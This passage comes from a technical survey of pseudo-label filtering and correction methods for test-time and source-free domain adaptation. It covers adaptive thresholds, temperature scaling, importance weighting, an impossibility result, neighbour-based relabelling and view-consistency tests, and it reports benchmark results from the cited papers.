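*Less is More* (Tan, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) adapts FreeMatch's idea to streams in which the target keeps changing. Its method, PLF, starts the threshold at $1/K$ and updates it after each batch. When average confidence has risen since the last batch, the threshold moves towards it. When confidence has fallen, the threshold is meant to fall too, but the printed formula lowers it only if the decay factor is negative. PLF then scales the threshold for each class by that class's average confidence. A separate loss term, class prior alignment, encourages the model to use all classes.

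Their ablation includes a fixed threshold of $1/K$. The top probability can't be lower than $1/K$, so this setting amounts to no filter. The table gives the error in per cent on the most severe corruptions.

| Filter | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed at $1/K$) | 16.2 | 32.1 | 62.4 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 15.9 | 32.1 | 62.1 |
| Adaptive, starting at $1/K$ | 15.2 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
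| Adaptive, with class prior alignment | 14.8 | 29.9 | 59.7 |

The fixed threshold lowered the error by at most 0.3 percentage points, and the adaptive one by 1.0 to 2.1. Most of the errors on ImageNet-C remained with either threshold. Tan and colleagues also report pseudo-label quality, but those figures are hard to reconcile with the error rates. For one unfiltered method on ImageNet-C, they give a label quality of 0.71 and an error of 62.7%. They acknowledge that PLF still depends on the classifier's confidence, especially under destructive shifts, and that it works less well with more classes.

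### Margins and candidate labels

PASLE, a more recent method from *Selective Label Enhancement Learning for Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Qiao et al., 2025), also uses the inputs that a threshold would discard. It compares the probabilities of the top two classes. If the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the input gets an ordinary pseudo label. Otherwise, PASLE rules out every class that trails the top one by more than $\tau$ and keeps the rest as candidates. With probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08 and $\tau=0.4$, the first two classes remain. The loss is then $-\log(0.62+0.30)$, so training raises their combined probability without specifying which one is correct. The threshold falls gradually, on the assumption that the model's predictions improve as it adapts.

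The method guarantees that the top class is truly the most probable one when the gap exceeds $\tau$ and every output probability is within $\tau/2$ of the true target probability. The top class can then lose at most $\tau/2$ and any rival can gain at most $\tau/2$, so their order can't reverse. But like the safe-subspace bound, this guarantee assumes that the model is already nearly right on the target, so it doesn't cover the confident errors in the one-dimensional example.

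On CIFAR-10-C, PASLE reached 76.7% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for the best of ten alternatives, 75.3% for new normalisation statistics alone and 20.7% without adaptation. Removing the candidate sets lowered accuracy on the four Office-Home styles by 0.2 to 1.2 points.

The choice of level involves a trade-off that Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptive Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding for Image Classification*, express as a bound. They train a classifier for images sent over a noisy wireless link. One term of the bound grows with the share $\delta_\tau$ of wrong labels among the retained examples, and another with the share $1-p_\tau$ of examples that the filter discards, where $h(u)=-u\log u-(1-u)\log(1-u)$:

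$$\underbrace{h(\delta_\tau)+\delta_\tau\log(K-1)}_{\text{wrong labels}}\;+\;\underbrace{h(p_\tau)+(1-p_\tau)\log K}_{\text{discarded inputs}}$$

In a test with a severe shift, from paintings to sketches in seven classes, 90% of the target images passed a threshold of 0.8, but only 68.7% of their pseudo labels were correct. With the labelled source images included, all of which pass, the first term is about 0.69 and the second about 0.29. Wrong labels therefore contribute most of the penalty, which seems to favour a higher threshold, though the bound may be loose. On an easier pair, from paintings to photographs, Li and colleagues tried five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9. Accuracy stayed between 93.0% and 94.5%, and the differences were within the variation between runs.

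### Temperature scaling and the order of labels

Recalibration changes the score instead of the cut-off. Temperature scaling divides all class scores by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

One chooses $T$ to make the probabilities fit held-out labelled source data as well as possible. A value above 1 lowers every confidence.

With two classes, the confidence after scaling is $\sigma(|z_1-z_2|/T)$. It rises with the gap between the two scores whatever $T$ is, so the order of the inputs never changes. The same holds for any strictly increasing function $g$ of the confidence, because

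$$c(x)\ge\tau\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g(c(x))\ge g(\tau)$$

At a fixed coverage, the filter therefore selects the same labels before and after rescaling, and the ROC curve stays the same. With $T=2$, a threshold of 0.95 on the new scale is equivalent to 0.997 on the old one. Recalibration can move the filter to a better point on the curve, but so can changing the threshold.

With more than two classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, because confidence depends on the gaps between the top score and all the others. Suppose input A has scores of 10, 9 and 0, and input B has 1.8, 0 and 0. At $T=1$, their confidences are 0.731 and 0.752, so B ranks higher. At $T=2$, they are 0.620 and 0.552, so A ranks higher. At low temperatures, the ranking depends mainly on the gap between the top two scores, while at high temperatures it depends mainly on how far the top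 score lies above the average. Either ranking might be better on a given target, but the usual procedure doesn't select for the better one because it fits $T$ to probabilities on the source.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, measured how well temperature scaling fitted on source data corrects the level of confidence under shift. On ImageNet with synthetic corruptions, it reduced the difference between a model's average confidence and its accuracy from 24.6 to 8.5 percentage points. It helped less when the test images showed kinds of object missing from the training data, where the difference fell only from 41.7 to 29.9 points.

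### Importance weighting

A temperature fitted on the source suits source inputs. Importance weighting tries to make source data stand in for the target by giving more weight to examples that are common there. Under covariate shift, the weight is $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, the ratio of the target and source densities. The weighted source data then give the retained accuracy on the target:

$$A(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[c(x)\ge\tau]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat y(x)=y]\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(x)\,\mathbf{1}[c(x)\ge\tau]\bigr]}$$

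One could use this to choose a threshold, or fit $T$ with the same weights. Both require labelled source data, an unchanged relation between inputs and labels, and a source that covers every kind of input in the target. The last condition is hard to meet when the source is renderings and the target is photographs, because hardly any renderings look like photographs.

Under label shift, the weights are ratios of class proportions, $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$. Garg and colleagues explain that these can be estimated from unlabelled target data by finding the class proportions that best account for the model's outputs, provided that no class's input distribution is a linear combination of the others'. In the diagnostic example, disease falls from 50% of patients to 5%, so the weights are 0.1 for diseased patients and 1.9 for healthy ones. The correction lowers a "disease" prediction from 0.95 to 0.50 and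 raises a "healthy" prediction from 0.95 to 0.997. Unlike a rescaling of confidence, it changes how the pseudo labels rank by confidence and can change the labels themselves, so it can improve the filter greatly if the shift really is a label shift.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Each of these corrections depends on an assumption about the shift, and Garg and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They assume that the source distribution $p_s(x,y)$ and the distribution of target inputs $p_t(x)$ are known exactly, and they let the classifier be any function of the input. Even then, one can determine every classifier's accuracy on the target only if the assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $p_t(y|x)$.

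The proof takes two possible targets that share the same inputs but differ in how probable each label is for some of them:

1. Consider the inputs where the two targets disagree about the probability of class 1.
2. Choose a classifier that predicts class 0 wherever the first target makes class 1 more probable than the second does, and class 1 wherever it makes it less probable.
3. This classifier has a higher error on the first target than on the second.
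4. The source data and the unlabelled target inputs are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them can give both errors correctly.

The one-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. Half of the target inputs are centred on 1 and half on 5. Both classes could have moved up by 3, or each input could have the same label probabilities as in the source, which is pure covariate shift.

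| Measure | Both classes moved by 3 | Label probabilities unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all pseudo labels (%) | 57.9 | 95.9 |
| Retained accuracy at 0.95 (%) | 63.3 | 99.6 |

The inputs, pseudo labels and confidences are the same in both columns. Importance weighting for covariate shift would give the right-hand figures in either case.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which the same data fit both covariate shift and label shift. They write that the two assumptions then imply different errors for every classifier. The theorem doesn't depend on this claim, which isn't quite true because the errors coincide if the source classes are equally common and the boundary lies midway between them.

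The result covers any filter that uses only source data, the trained model and unlabelled target inputs. Such a filter keeps the same labels in both columns, no matter how it combines confidence with neighbouring inputs or earlier predictions. It therefore can't guarantee the accuracy of those labels without an assumption about the shift. A second model trained on other data can add information, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate that model is on the target.

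Confidence can still be informative on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues themselves propose a simple estimator that uses it. They choose a threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error, then use the share of target inputs below the same threshold to estimate the target error. On most of their datasets, the estimate was within about 6 percentage points of the true error on average, but it was off by 18 points on the test with unfamiliar kinds of object. In the one-dimensional example, it would predict an error of about 5% when the true error could be 42.1%. Even a good estimate of the overall error doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

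### Losses that reduce the effect of doubtful labels

If no filter can be sure to remove the wrong labels, one alternative is to train on all of them with a loss that reacts less to mistakes. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) uses the generalised cross-entropy

$$\ell=\frac{1-p_{\hat y}(x)^q}{q},\qquad 0<q\le 1$$

Generalized cross-entropy approaches ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ goes to zero and is equivalent to mean absolute error at $q=1$. Its gradient on the class scores is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p_{\hat y}^{\,q}$. With $q=0.8$, a pseudo label that the model gives probability 0.95 keeps 96% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, and one given probability 0.10 keeps 16%. The loss therefore works much like a gradual threshold and hardly reduces the influence of confident errors.

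The same work compares the two losses at three confidence thresholds, using a ResNet-50 on held-out ImageNet corruptions. The table gives the mean corruption error, the error relative to that of AlexNet, an older network. Without adaptation, this error was 69.5%.

| Loss | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.8 | 51.9 | 52.4 |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 49.7 | 49.9 | 51.8 |

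Cross-entropy benefited from a threshold, while the robust loss did best without one and beat cross-entropy at every setting. On the 15 main corruptions, the robust loss had an error of 50.5%, compared with 51.2% for EATA, 53.5% for Tent and 76.7% without adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, however, plain entropy minimisation had an error of 8.5%, slightly lower than the robust loss's 9.0%.

The robust loss didn't make self-training stable, either. Both it and entropy minimisation collapsed after enough passes through the data, and both raised the average calibration error on ImageNet-C from 2.3% to 10.6%. On harder shifts, self-training cut a large network's error on clip art from 45.0% to 37.9% but raised it on infographics from 77.9% to 94.3%. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a standard ResNet-50 misclassifies, so every initial pseudo label is wrong. Self-training with the robust loss raised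 accuracy there from 0% to 0.13%, about the level of random guessing.

### Buying a few true labels

True target labels provide the information that the impossibility result shows is missing. Even a small random sample is enough to estimate what share of a filter's retained labels are correct. If the true share is 63%, checking 100 retained labels at random usually gives an estimate within 10 percentage points of it. That would be enough to distinguish the two columns of the earlier table.

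Active test-time adaptation also trains on the labels it buys. WISE-ATTA, the method of Huzaifa and colleagues, works within a budget, such as one label for every two batches of 64 images. It has to decide when to buy a label and for which image:

1. It counts the low-entropy predictions in each new batch. If the count is high compared with recent batches, it requests a label. The model's confidence thus still matters, but only for the timing.
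2. Within the chosen batch, it picks the image whose prediction differs most from that of a slowly updated copy of the model. A large difference means that the model's prediction for this image is still changing.
3. The model trains on the true label with cross-entropy and on the batch with entropy minimisation.

The table compares WISE-ATTA, which uses one label per batch, with ETA, which uses none. The last two rows are averages over three image collections with natural shifts.

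| Test | ETA error (%) | WISE-ATTA error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one continuous stream | 56.9 | 53.3 |
| ImageNet-C, reset at each corruption | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| Natural shifts, ResNet-50 | 72.7 | 70.9 |
| Natural shifts, Vision Transformer | 61.4 | 56.6 |

The labels cover 1.6% of the images. They help most on the continuous stream and with the Vision Transformer, and very little when the model is reset for each corruption.

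Smaller label budgets can also have a large effect. On artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, one label per 320 images cut the ResNet-50's error from 58.0% to 53.9%. But ETA reached 54.0% on the same images without any labels, so a good filter helped about as much there as a very small label budget. WISE-ATTA did nearly as well with 0.6 labels per batch as with one. Huzaifa and colleagues also found that active methods get much worse when labels arrive late, which could be a serious problem when human experts have to supply the labels.

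## Checking a label against neighbouring inputs

The filters discussed so far accept or reject a target input's pseudo label based only on the model's output for that input. Source-free methods often use the rest of the target dataset too. They compare inputs by their features, the vector the network passes to its final layer, the classifier.

Checking a label against neighbouring inputs relies on two assumptions. The first is that inputs with similar features belong to the same true class, which is Lee's cluster assumption applied to features. The second is that the shift degrades the features less than it degrades the classifier. For example, photographs of knives might still form their own group even though a classifier trained on renderings mislabels most of them. If both assumptions hold, the group can be used to correct the labels inside it. None of the three methods below discards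 labels by confidence.

### SHOT: distance to class centres

SHOT, one of the adapted models compared earlier, comes from Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*. It freezes the source classifier and trains only the part of the network that computes the features $g(x)$. Before each pass through the target data, it relabels every image:

1. The network computes the features and class probabilities of all target images.
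2. Each class gets a centre, or centroid, which is the average of all features weighted by the probability of that class:

$$c_k=\frac{\sum_x p_k(x)\,g(x)}{\sum_x p_k(x)}$$

3. Each image gets the label of the nearest centroid by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors.
4. The centroids are now recomputed as plain averages over the images with each label, and every image gets a label again.

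Liang and colleagues found that one such update was enough. SHOT also minimises the entropy of each output and, to prevent collapse, adds a diversity term that pushes the average output towards equal class shares. Liang and colleagues tested these parts separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent, which for VisDA-2017 is averaged over classes.

| Training signal | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 |
|---|---|---|
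| No adaptation | 60.2 | 46.6 |
| Model's own pseudo labels | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| Centroid labels | 68.9 | 80.7 |
| Entropy and diversity terms | 70.5 | 80.4 |
| Both terms, with the model's own pseudo labels | 70.3 | 82.9 |
| Both terms, with centroid labels | 71.8 | 82.9 |

Used alone, centroid labels beat the model's own labels by four to five points. With the other two terms added, the advantage shrinks to 1.5 points on Office-Home and disappears on VisDA-2017. The diversity term matters a lot, since entropy minimisation without it reached only 63.3% on VisDA-2017 and 55.5% on Office-Home, which is worse than no adaptation.

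### NRC: neighbours that choose each other

A single centroid describes a class poorly if its images form several separate groups. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploiting the Intrinsic Neighborhood Structure for Source-free Domain Adaptation*, use small neighbourhoods instead. On Office-Home's art-to-photograph pair, they found about 75% of nearest neighbours had the correct label before adaptation. Liang and colleagues' unadapted model classified 74.8% of the images correctly for the same pair. A single neighbour's label therefore seems about as reliable as the image's own, so any gain has to come from combining neighbours or choosing them well.

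Yang and colleagues' method, Neighborhood Reciprocity Clustering (NRC), does both:

1. Two memory banks hold the features and the class probabilities of every target image. The program refreshes the entries for each new batch.
2. For each image $x_i$, it finds the nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, five on VisDA-2017 and three on Office-Home.
3. A neighbour $x_j$ is reciprocal if $x_i$ is also among the nearest neighbours of $x_j$. Reciprocal neighbours get a weight $A_{ij}$ of 1 and the others get 0.1.
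4. Training pulls the image's output towards those of its neighbours by minimising

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}A_{ij}\,p(x_j)\cdot p(x_i)$$

The product $p(x_j)\cdot p(x_i)$ is largest when the model assigns all its probability to the same class for both images. Reciprocity helps with images at the edge of a cluster. The nearest neighbours of an unusual truck might be buses, but those buses probably have other buses closer to them, so the relation is one-sided and gets a low weight.

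NRC also uses the neighbours of each neighbour, with a weight of 0.1, and counts an image twice if it appears in two lists. Another term keeps each image's output close to its own current prediction, and a diversity term again favours equal class shares.

The weights are essential. With only direct neighbours, weighted equally, accuracy was 69.1% on Office-Home and 81.5% on VisDA-2017. Reciprocal weighting raised this to 71.1% and 82.7%, and adding the neighbours' neighbours raised it to 72.2% and 85.9%. When Yang and colleagues gave all these neighbours equal weight, accuracy fell to 65.2% and 61.2%. Adding neighbours can evidently lower accuracy a lot when many of them belong to other classes.

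### AdaContrast: a soft vote

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Test-Time Adaptation*, replace each pseudo label with the result of a vote. Their method, AdaContrast, keeps a queue of features and probabilities from earlier target images, computed by a slowly updated copy of the model. For each new image it finds the $n$ nearest entries, 11 in the main experiments, and averages their probabilities:

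$$\hat p_k(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(x)}p_k(x_j)$$

The class with the largest average becomes the pseudo label, and the model trains to predict it on a heavily distorted copy of the image, as in FixMatch. Suppose the model labels a photograph of a truck "bus" with confidence 0.97, which would pass a threshold of 0.95. Its five nearest neighbours have these outputs:

| Neighbour | Bus | Truck | Car |
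|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.08 |

The new label is "truck", even though one neighbour has the same wrong label as the original. Isolated confident errors like this may be fairly uncommon, because the final layer computes each class score as a linear function of the features, so two images with almost identical features get almost identical outputs. A vote can overturn a confident label only if the neighbours are some distance away in feature space.

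With two classes and five neighbours whose errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time if each neighbour is right 75% of the time, but only 32% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. As with thresholds within a class, the effect reverses at 50%: voting raises accuracy when each neighbour is right more than half the time and lowers it when each is right less than half the time. With more classes, the correct label can win with fewer than half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among several classes.

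Plain pseudo-labelling reached 55.0% accuracy on VisDA-2017, and replacing it with the vote raised accuracy to 86.5%. The vote doesn't account for all of the gain, because the new version also updated its labels with every batch instead of once per pass. Raising the learning rate tenfold cut the new version's accuracy to 9.9%, about the level of random guessing among twelve classes. Chen and colleagues report that the training loss didn't diverge, so monitoring it wouldn't have revealed the failure.

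The full method avoids this by also training the features directly, since the reliability of a vote among neighbours depends on the feature space, which changes during training. It uses contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of two distorted copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images unless their pseudo labels match. With this addition, accuracy at the high learning rate recovered to 84.3%.

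### Costs and results

All three methods use networks that reduce each image's features to 256 numbers. At four bytes per number, storing the features of all 55,388 VisDA-2017 photographs takes about 57 megabytes. Comparing one image with every stored image takes about 14 million multiplications, while comparing it with SHOT's twelve centroids takes about 3,000. NRC also searches for each neighbour's neighbours, so it needs up to six searches per image on VisDA-2017.

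In practice, checking neighbours takes a moderate amount of time and memory. Yang and colleagues measured 541 seconds per pass for NRC and 619 for SHOT, which recomputes all its labels for each pass. A memory bank holding 5% of the images cut NRC's time to 499 seconds and its accuracy from 85.9% to 85.1%. AdaContrast reached 84.4% with 512 entries in its queue and 86.3% with 2,048, half a point less than with the whole dataset.

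A small queue also lets the vote work on streaming data. AdaContrast reached 78.7% accuracy on VisDA-2017 when it processed each image only once. It used the model's direct predictions for the first 2,048 images, until the queue was full.

The next table shows the main results in per cent. The VisDA-2017 average covers all twelve classes, and the last three columns cover individual classes. Chen and colleagues didn't test Office-Home. On DomainNet-126, a dataset with 126 classes in four styles, AdaContrast reached 67.8% and SHOT 67.1%.

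| Method | Office-Home | VisDA-2017 average | Knives | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.2 | 46.6 | 6.3 | 67.6 | 8.0 |
| SHOT | 71.8 | 82.9 | 94.9 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| NRC | 72.2 | 85.9 | 95.9 | 62.4 | 59.7 |
| AdaContrast | not tested | 86.8 | 93.8 | 77.3 | 49.7 |

### When a whole cluster crosses the boundary

In the one-dimensional example, the shift moves the centre of the negative class from $-2$ to 1, while the classifier's boundary stays at 0. With $x$ as the feature, suppose a negative input at 1 has neighbours at 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The model labels all five "positive", with confidences of 0.961, 0.973, 0.988, 0.992 and 0.995. Their average is 0.982, the same as the model's confidence in its wrong label for the input at 1. The true probability that any of these inputs is positive is at most about 0.1%.

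The neighbours here belong to the same class as the input, so the cluster assumption holds. The vote fails because they all have the same wrong label. Reciprocal weighting wouldn't help, and adding more neighbours would help only if they included inputs on the other side of the boundary.

SHOT's centroids do better in this example. Cosine distance is useless with a single feature, so suppose the method uses ordinary distance. The weighted centroids lie at $-0.33$ and 3.33, so the first relabelling moves the boundary to their midpoint, 1.50. The recomputed centroids lie at 0.49 and 4.33, which moves the boundary to 2.41 and raises accuracy from 57.9% to 95.8%. The correction works because the positive inputs around 5 pull the positive centroid far to the right, which leaves most negative inputs closer to the negative centroid.

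But the correction is right only if the two clusters are the two classes. If the same inputs came from pure covariate shift, the centroid method would move the boundary in the same way and lower accuracy from 95.9% to about 63%. The cluster assumption rules out this second case, but by Garg and colleagues' impossibility result, the unlabelled inputs cannot show whether the assumption is correct.

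### Misleading neighbours on VisDA-2017

Yi and colleagues measured how often neighbours have misleading pseudo labels on real images. They ran an unadapted source model on VisDA-2017 and found the images whose features were most similar to those of each target image. They call a neighbour misleading if its pseudo label differs from the target image's true class, and over-confident if the model also predicts that label with a score above 0.75.

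In every class, a large proportion of neighbours were misleading, and some of these were over-confident, so raising a confidence threshold to 0.75 would not remove them all. Yi and colleagues conclude that methods like SHOT and NRC can accumulate errors during training. They add that over-confident misleading neighbours only loosely match their theory of unbounded label noise.

A neighbour can mislead in two ways. It may belong to another class because the features mix the classes, or it may belong to the right class but have the wrong label, as in the one-dimensional example. The second problem must be severe for knives, since an unadapted model labels only 6.3% of them correctly. If a knife's neighbours were typical knives, about 94% of them would have the wrong label.

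Even so, all three methods ended with at least 93% accuracy on knives, so misleading neighbours at the start don't necessarily prevent high final accuracy. The methods keep changing the features instead of voting once on fixed ones, and their diversity terms push the model to predict classes it has neglected. Those terms assume equal class shares, which is wrong for VisDA-2017, but they still push in the right direction for a class that the model almost never predicts.

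Cars and trucks are a harder case. None of the three methods reached 60% accuracy on trucks, and both SHOT and NRC recognised fewer cars than the unadapted model did. Cars make up much more than a twelfth of the photographs, so pushing the model to predict all twelve classes equally often could replace some correct car labels with wrong ones. Cars and trucks also look alike, and their features may overlap enough that many neighbours belong to the wrong class. These explanations are only inferences from the class accuracies.

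Neighbours are therefore most useful for correcting isolated errors in a cluster whose labels are mostly right. A local vote can't repair a cluster whose labels are nearly all wrong in the same way, and no use of neighbours can separate classes that the features have merged. The large gains on knives also depended on pressure from outside the neighbourhood. Yi and colleagues' remedy also encourages agreement with the model's earlier predictions, which modestly improves NRC as well.

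### Weighting labels by the neighbours' uncertainty

Neighbours also provide a measure of doubt. Litrico, Del Bue and Morerio (2023), in *Guiding Pseudo-labels with Uncertainty Estimation for Source-free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use a soft vote like AdaContrast's and then weight each label by how far the neighbours agree. With $H(\hat p)$ as the entropy of the averaged output and $K$ classes, the weight is

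$$w(x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{H(\hat p(x))}{\log K}\right)$$

The weight is 1 when all neighbours predict the same class with certainty and 0.37 when their average prediction is spread evenly over all classes, so every label keeps some weight. Litrico and colleagues wanted to keep inputs near the class boundaries, whose neighbours naturally disagree.

They also use negative learning. Instead of training the model to predict the pseudo label, they pick one of the other classes at random and train the model to lower that class's probability. If the pseudo label is wrong, the random class is the true one only one time in eleven on VisDA-2017, so most updates do no direct harm.

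They added the parts one at a time on VisDA-2017:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neighbour vote alone | 52.3 |
| With contrastive learning | 78.9 |
| With negative learning | 82.1 |
| With past labels used in the contrastive part | 85.8 |
| With uncertainty weights | 90.0 |

The gradual weights added more than four points, but replacing them with a hard cut-off on the neighbours' entropy gave 85.9%, almost the same as no weighting. The shape of the weights also mattered, since a linear version reached only 85.1%.

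The full method recognised 91.8% of the cars and 81.0% of the trucks, far more than the three earlier methods. On DomainNet-126 it reached 69.6%, compared with AdaContrast's 67.8%. During training on VisDA-2017, the accuracy of the pseudo labels rose steadily with Litrico and colleagues' method and declined with AdaContrast.

The result for the vote alone is hard to reconcile with that of Chen and colleagues, who got 86.5% from a very similar vote without contrastive learning. The two groups' settings must differ in a way that affects the result, and the collapse at a high learning rate suggests that the vote alone is sensitive to such settings. Relying on the vote without the other parts would be risky.

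Uncertainty weighting reduces the influence of labels that neighbours disagree on, so it doesn't solve the problem of a cluster that has crossed the boundary, where neighbours can agree on the wrong label. In the truck example, the neighbours disagree somewhat, so the corrected label gets a weight of 0.49. In the one-dimensional example, the neighbours agree almost perfectly on the wrong label, which gets a weight of 0.88.

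### Other corrections based on structure

Several methods combine neighbourhood or cluster structure with a filter. *Uncertainty-Aware Pseudo-Label Filtering for Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) repeats a distance-weighted vote several times, using the corrected labels from each round in the next. It then ranks images within each predicted class instead of across the whole dataset, which prevents the filter from dropping an entire class.

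*Energy-Based Pseudo-Label Refining for Source-free Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts from cluster-based labels and filters them by energy, a score calculated from the network's outputs. It uses one threshold for each class and another for the whole dataset. The method averaged 73.2% accuracy on Office-Home, one point above NRC and 1.4 points above SHOT. The gain is small for four years of work, although it was measured on only one benchmark and with an older kind of network.

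For graph data, the links offer a second source of structure. *Nested Graph Pseudo-Label Refinement for Noisy Label Domain Adaptation Learning* (2025) trains two branches, one based on learned features and the other on the pattern of links. Each branch selects reliable target examples for the other to train on. Because the selected labels may still be wrong, the method also adds a regularisation term. Wang and colleagues' safe subspace, described earlier, also belongs to this group.

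Diamant, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *De-Confusing Pseudo-Labels in Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, avoid memory banks, which they consider a burden on small devices. They label the images once, using centroids, and then learn a matrix $T$ of the probabilities that each true class receives each pseudo label:

$$p(\tilde y\mid x)=T\,p(y\mid x)$$

Suppose 30% of trucks get the label "bus" and buses are always labelled correctly. If the model gives an image a 0.9 probability of being a truck and 0.1 of being a bus, the predicted probability of the label "bus" is $0.3\times0.9+0.1=0.37$. A wrong "bus" label then gives a loss of 0.99, instead of the 2.30 that a probability of 0.1 would give, so training on it moves the model much less away from the correct prediction.

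This handles systematic confusion between classes, which a neighbour vote can't. But the method assumes that inputs from each class receive the correct label more often than any other label. An unadapted model's labels for knives on VisDA-2017 would violate that assumption. Diamant and colleagues reduce the risk by computing the centroids from the features of a separate, larger pretrained network.

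True labels can correct an error that all of an input's neighbours share. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that correcting every uncertain input from its neighbours can easily add errors. Its method stores a few true labels it has obtained and corrects a prediction only if the two nearest labelled inputs have the same label and are close enough to the new input. In the one-dimensional example, two inputs near 1 with true negative labels would be enough to overturn the label that five pseudo-labelled neighbours had confirmed.

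## Checking a label across altered inputs and other models

Another way to check a pseudo label is to get a second prediction for the same input. It can come from an altered copy of the input, a perturbed copy of the model or a separately trained model. Adaptation methods use second predictions for three kinds of test:

- Stability: a change that leaves the object intact, such as a crop or a new colour balance, shouldn't change the label.
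- Sensitivity: a change that destroys the object, such as shuffling pieces of the image, should lower the label's probability.
- Agreement: a perturbed or different model should give the same label.

The stability and agreement tests assume that errors differ between views or models. If every view leads to the same mistake, their agreement is no evidence that the label is correct.

### Independent and shared errors

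Suppose a model labels two views of each image, each label has a 60% chance of being correct, and a filter keeps an image only if the two labels match. With two classes and independent errors, both labels are correct for 36% of the images and both are wrong for 16%. The filter keeps 52% of the images, and 69.2% of those have the correct label.

The test works much better with more classes if the errors are spread across them. With twelve classes and errors spread evenly over the eleven wrong ones, both labels are wrong and identical for only 1.5% of the images, and 96.1% of the retained labels are correct.

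If the errors are fully correlated, every view of an image gets the same label. The filter then keeps every image, and retained accuracy stays at 60% no matter how many views it compares.

Real cases probably lie in between. The next table still uses twelve classes but assumes that all views give the same answer on some images and err independently on the rest. The shared answer is correct 60% of the time. The filter keeps an image only if all views agree.

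| Images with a shared answer (%) | Two views: coverage (%) | Two views: retained accuracy (%) | Five views: coverage (%) | Five views: retained accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 96.1 | 7.8 | over 99.9 |
| 10 | 43.7 | 87.9 | 17.0 | 76.5 |
| 50 | 68.7 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 62.9 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |

Even a small fraction of errors shared across views greatly weakens the check and reverses the effect of adding views. Five independent views rarely all agree, so requiring more views to agree mostly removes the images on which the views are independent. The images with a shared answer always pass, so they make up more and more of what remains.

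### Committees of altered images

SENTRY (Prabhu, Khare and colleagues, 2021) applies the stability test using several randomly altered copies of each target image. Training lowers the entropy of the prediction if most copies get the same label as the original, and raises it if most get a different label. SENTRY also balances the classes using pseudo labels and trains on labelled source data.

C-SFDA, a source-free method from 2023, also uses predictions across altered copies. It treats a label as reliable if the average confidence is high and the predictions vary little. It trains on the most reliable labels first and adds others gradually, so it does not need a memory bank of neighbours.

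These tests can catch errors that depend on the exact framing or lighting of an image, but they are less effective at catching errors caused by the background. Cropping or recolouring a photo of a landbird on water usually leaves plenty of water in the picture, so a model that relies on the background will give every copy the same wrong label.

Results on Waterbirds fit this. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* reports that SENTRY, without its source-data loss, raised average accuracy from 83.2% to 85.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 60.9%. MEMO, which makes 64 altered copies of an image and minimises the entropy of their average prediction, lowered worst-group accuracy to 50.5%. MEMO trains the model to agree across the copies without first testing whether it does, so it can reinforce a mistake the model makes on all of them.

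### Destroying the object

The same paper proposes a test that works the other way round. Its method, DeYO (short for "Destroy Your Object"), cuts the image into a grid of four by four patches and shuffles them. This breaks up the object's shape but preserves most local colour and texture, including those of the background. The pseudo-label probability difference (PLPD) is the resulting fall in the probability of the pseudo label, where $x'$ is the shuffled image:

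$$\mathrm{PLPD}(x)=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x')$$

The linear classifier from the discussion of spurious features shows why this can catch errors based on the background. It gave two images the same score of 4 and confidence of 0.982, the first because of its shape and the second because of its background. If shuffling removes the shape and leaves the background, the first image's score falls to 0 and its probability to 0.5, so its PLPD is 0.482. The second image's score stays at 4, so its PLPD is 0. A PLPD threshold of 0.2 keeps the first image and discards the second, which no entropy threshold can do.

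DeYO keeps an image if its entropy is below $0.5\log K$ and its PLPD is above a threshold between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on the test. It then minimises the entropy of its predictions on the images it kept, giving more weight to those with low entropy and high PLPD. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the two datasets with spurious features.

| Method | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group |
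|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.4 | 20.1 | 83.2 | 64.9 |
| MEMO | 63.8 | 6.2 | 82.3 | 50.5 |
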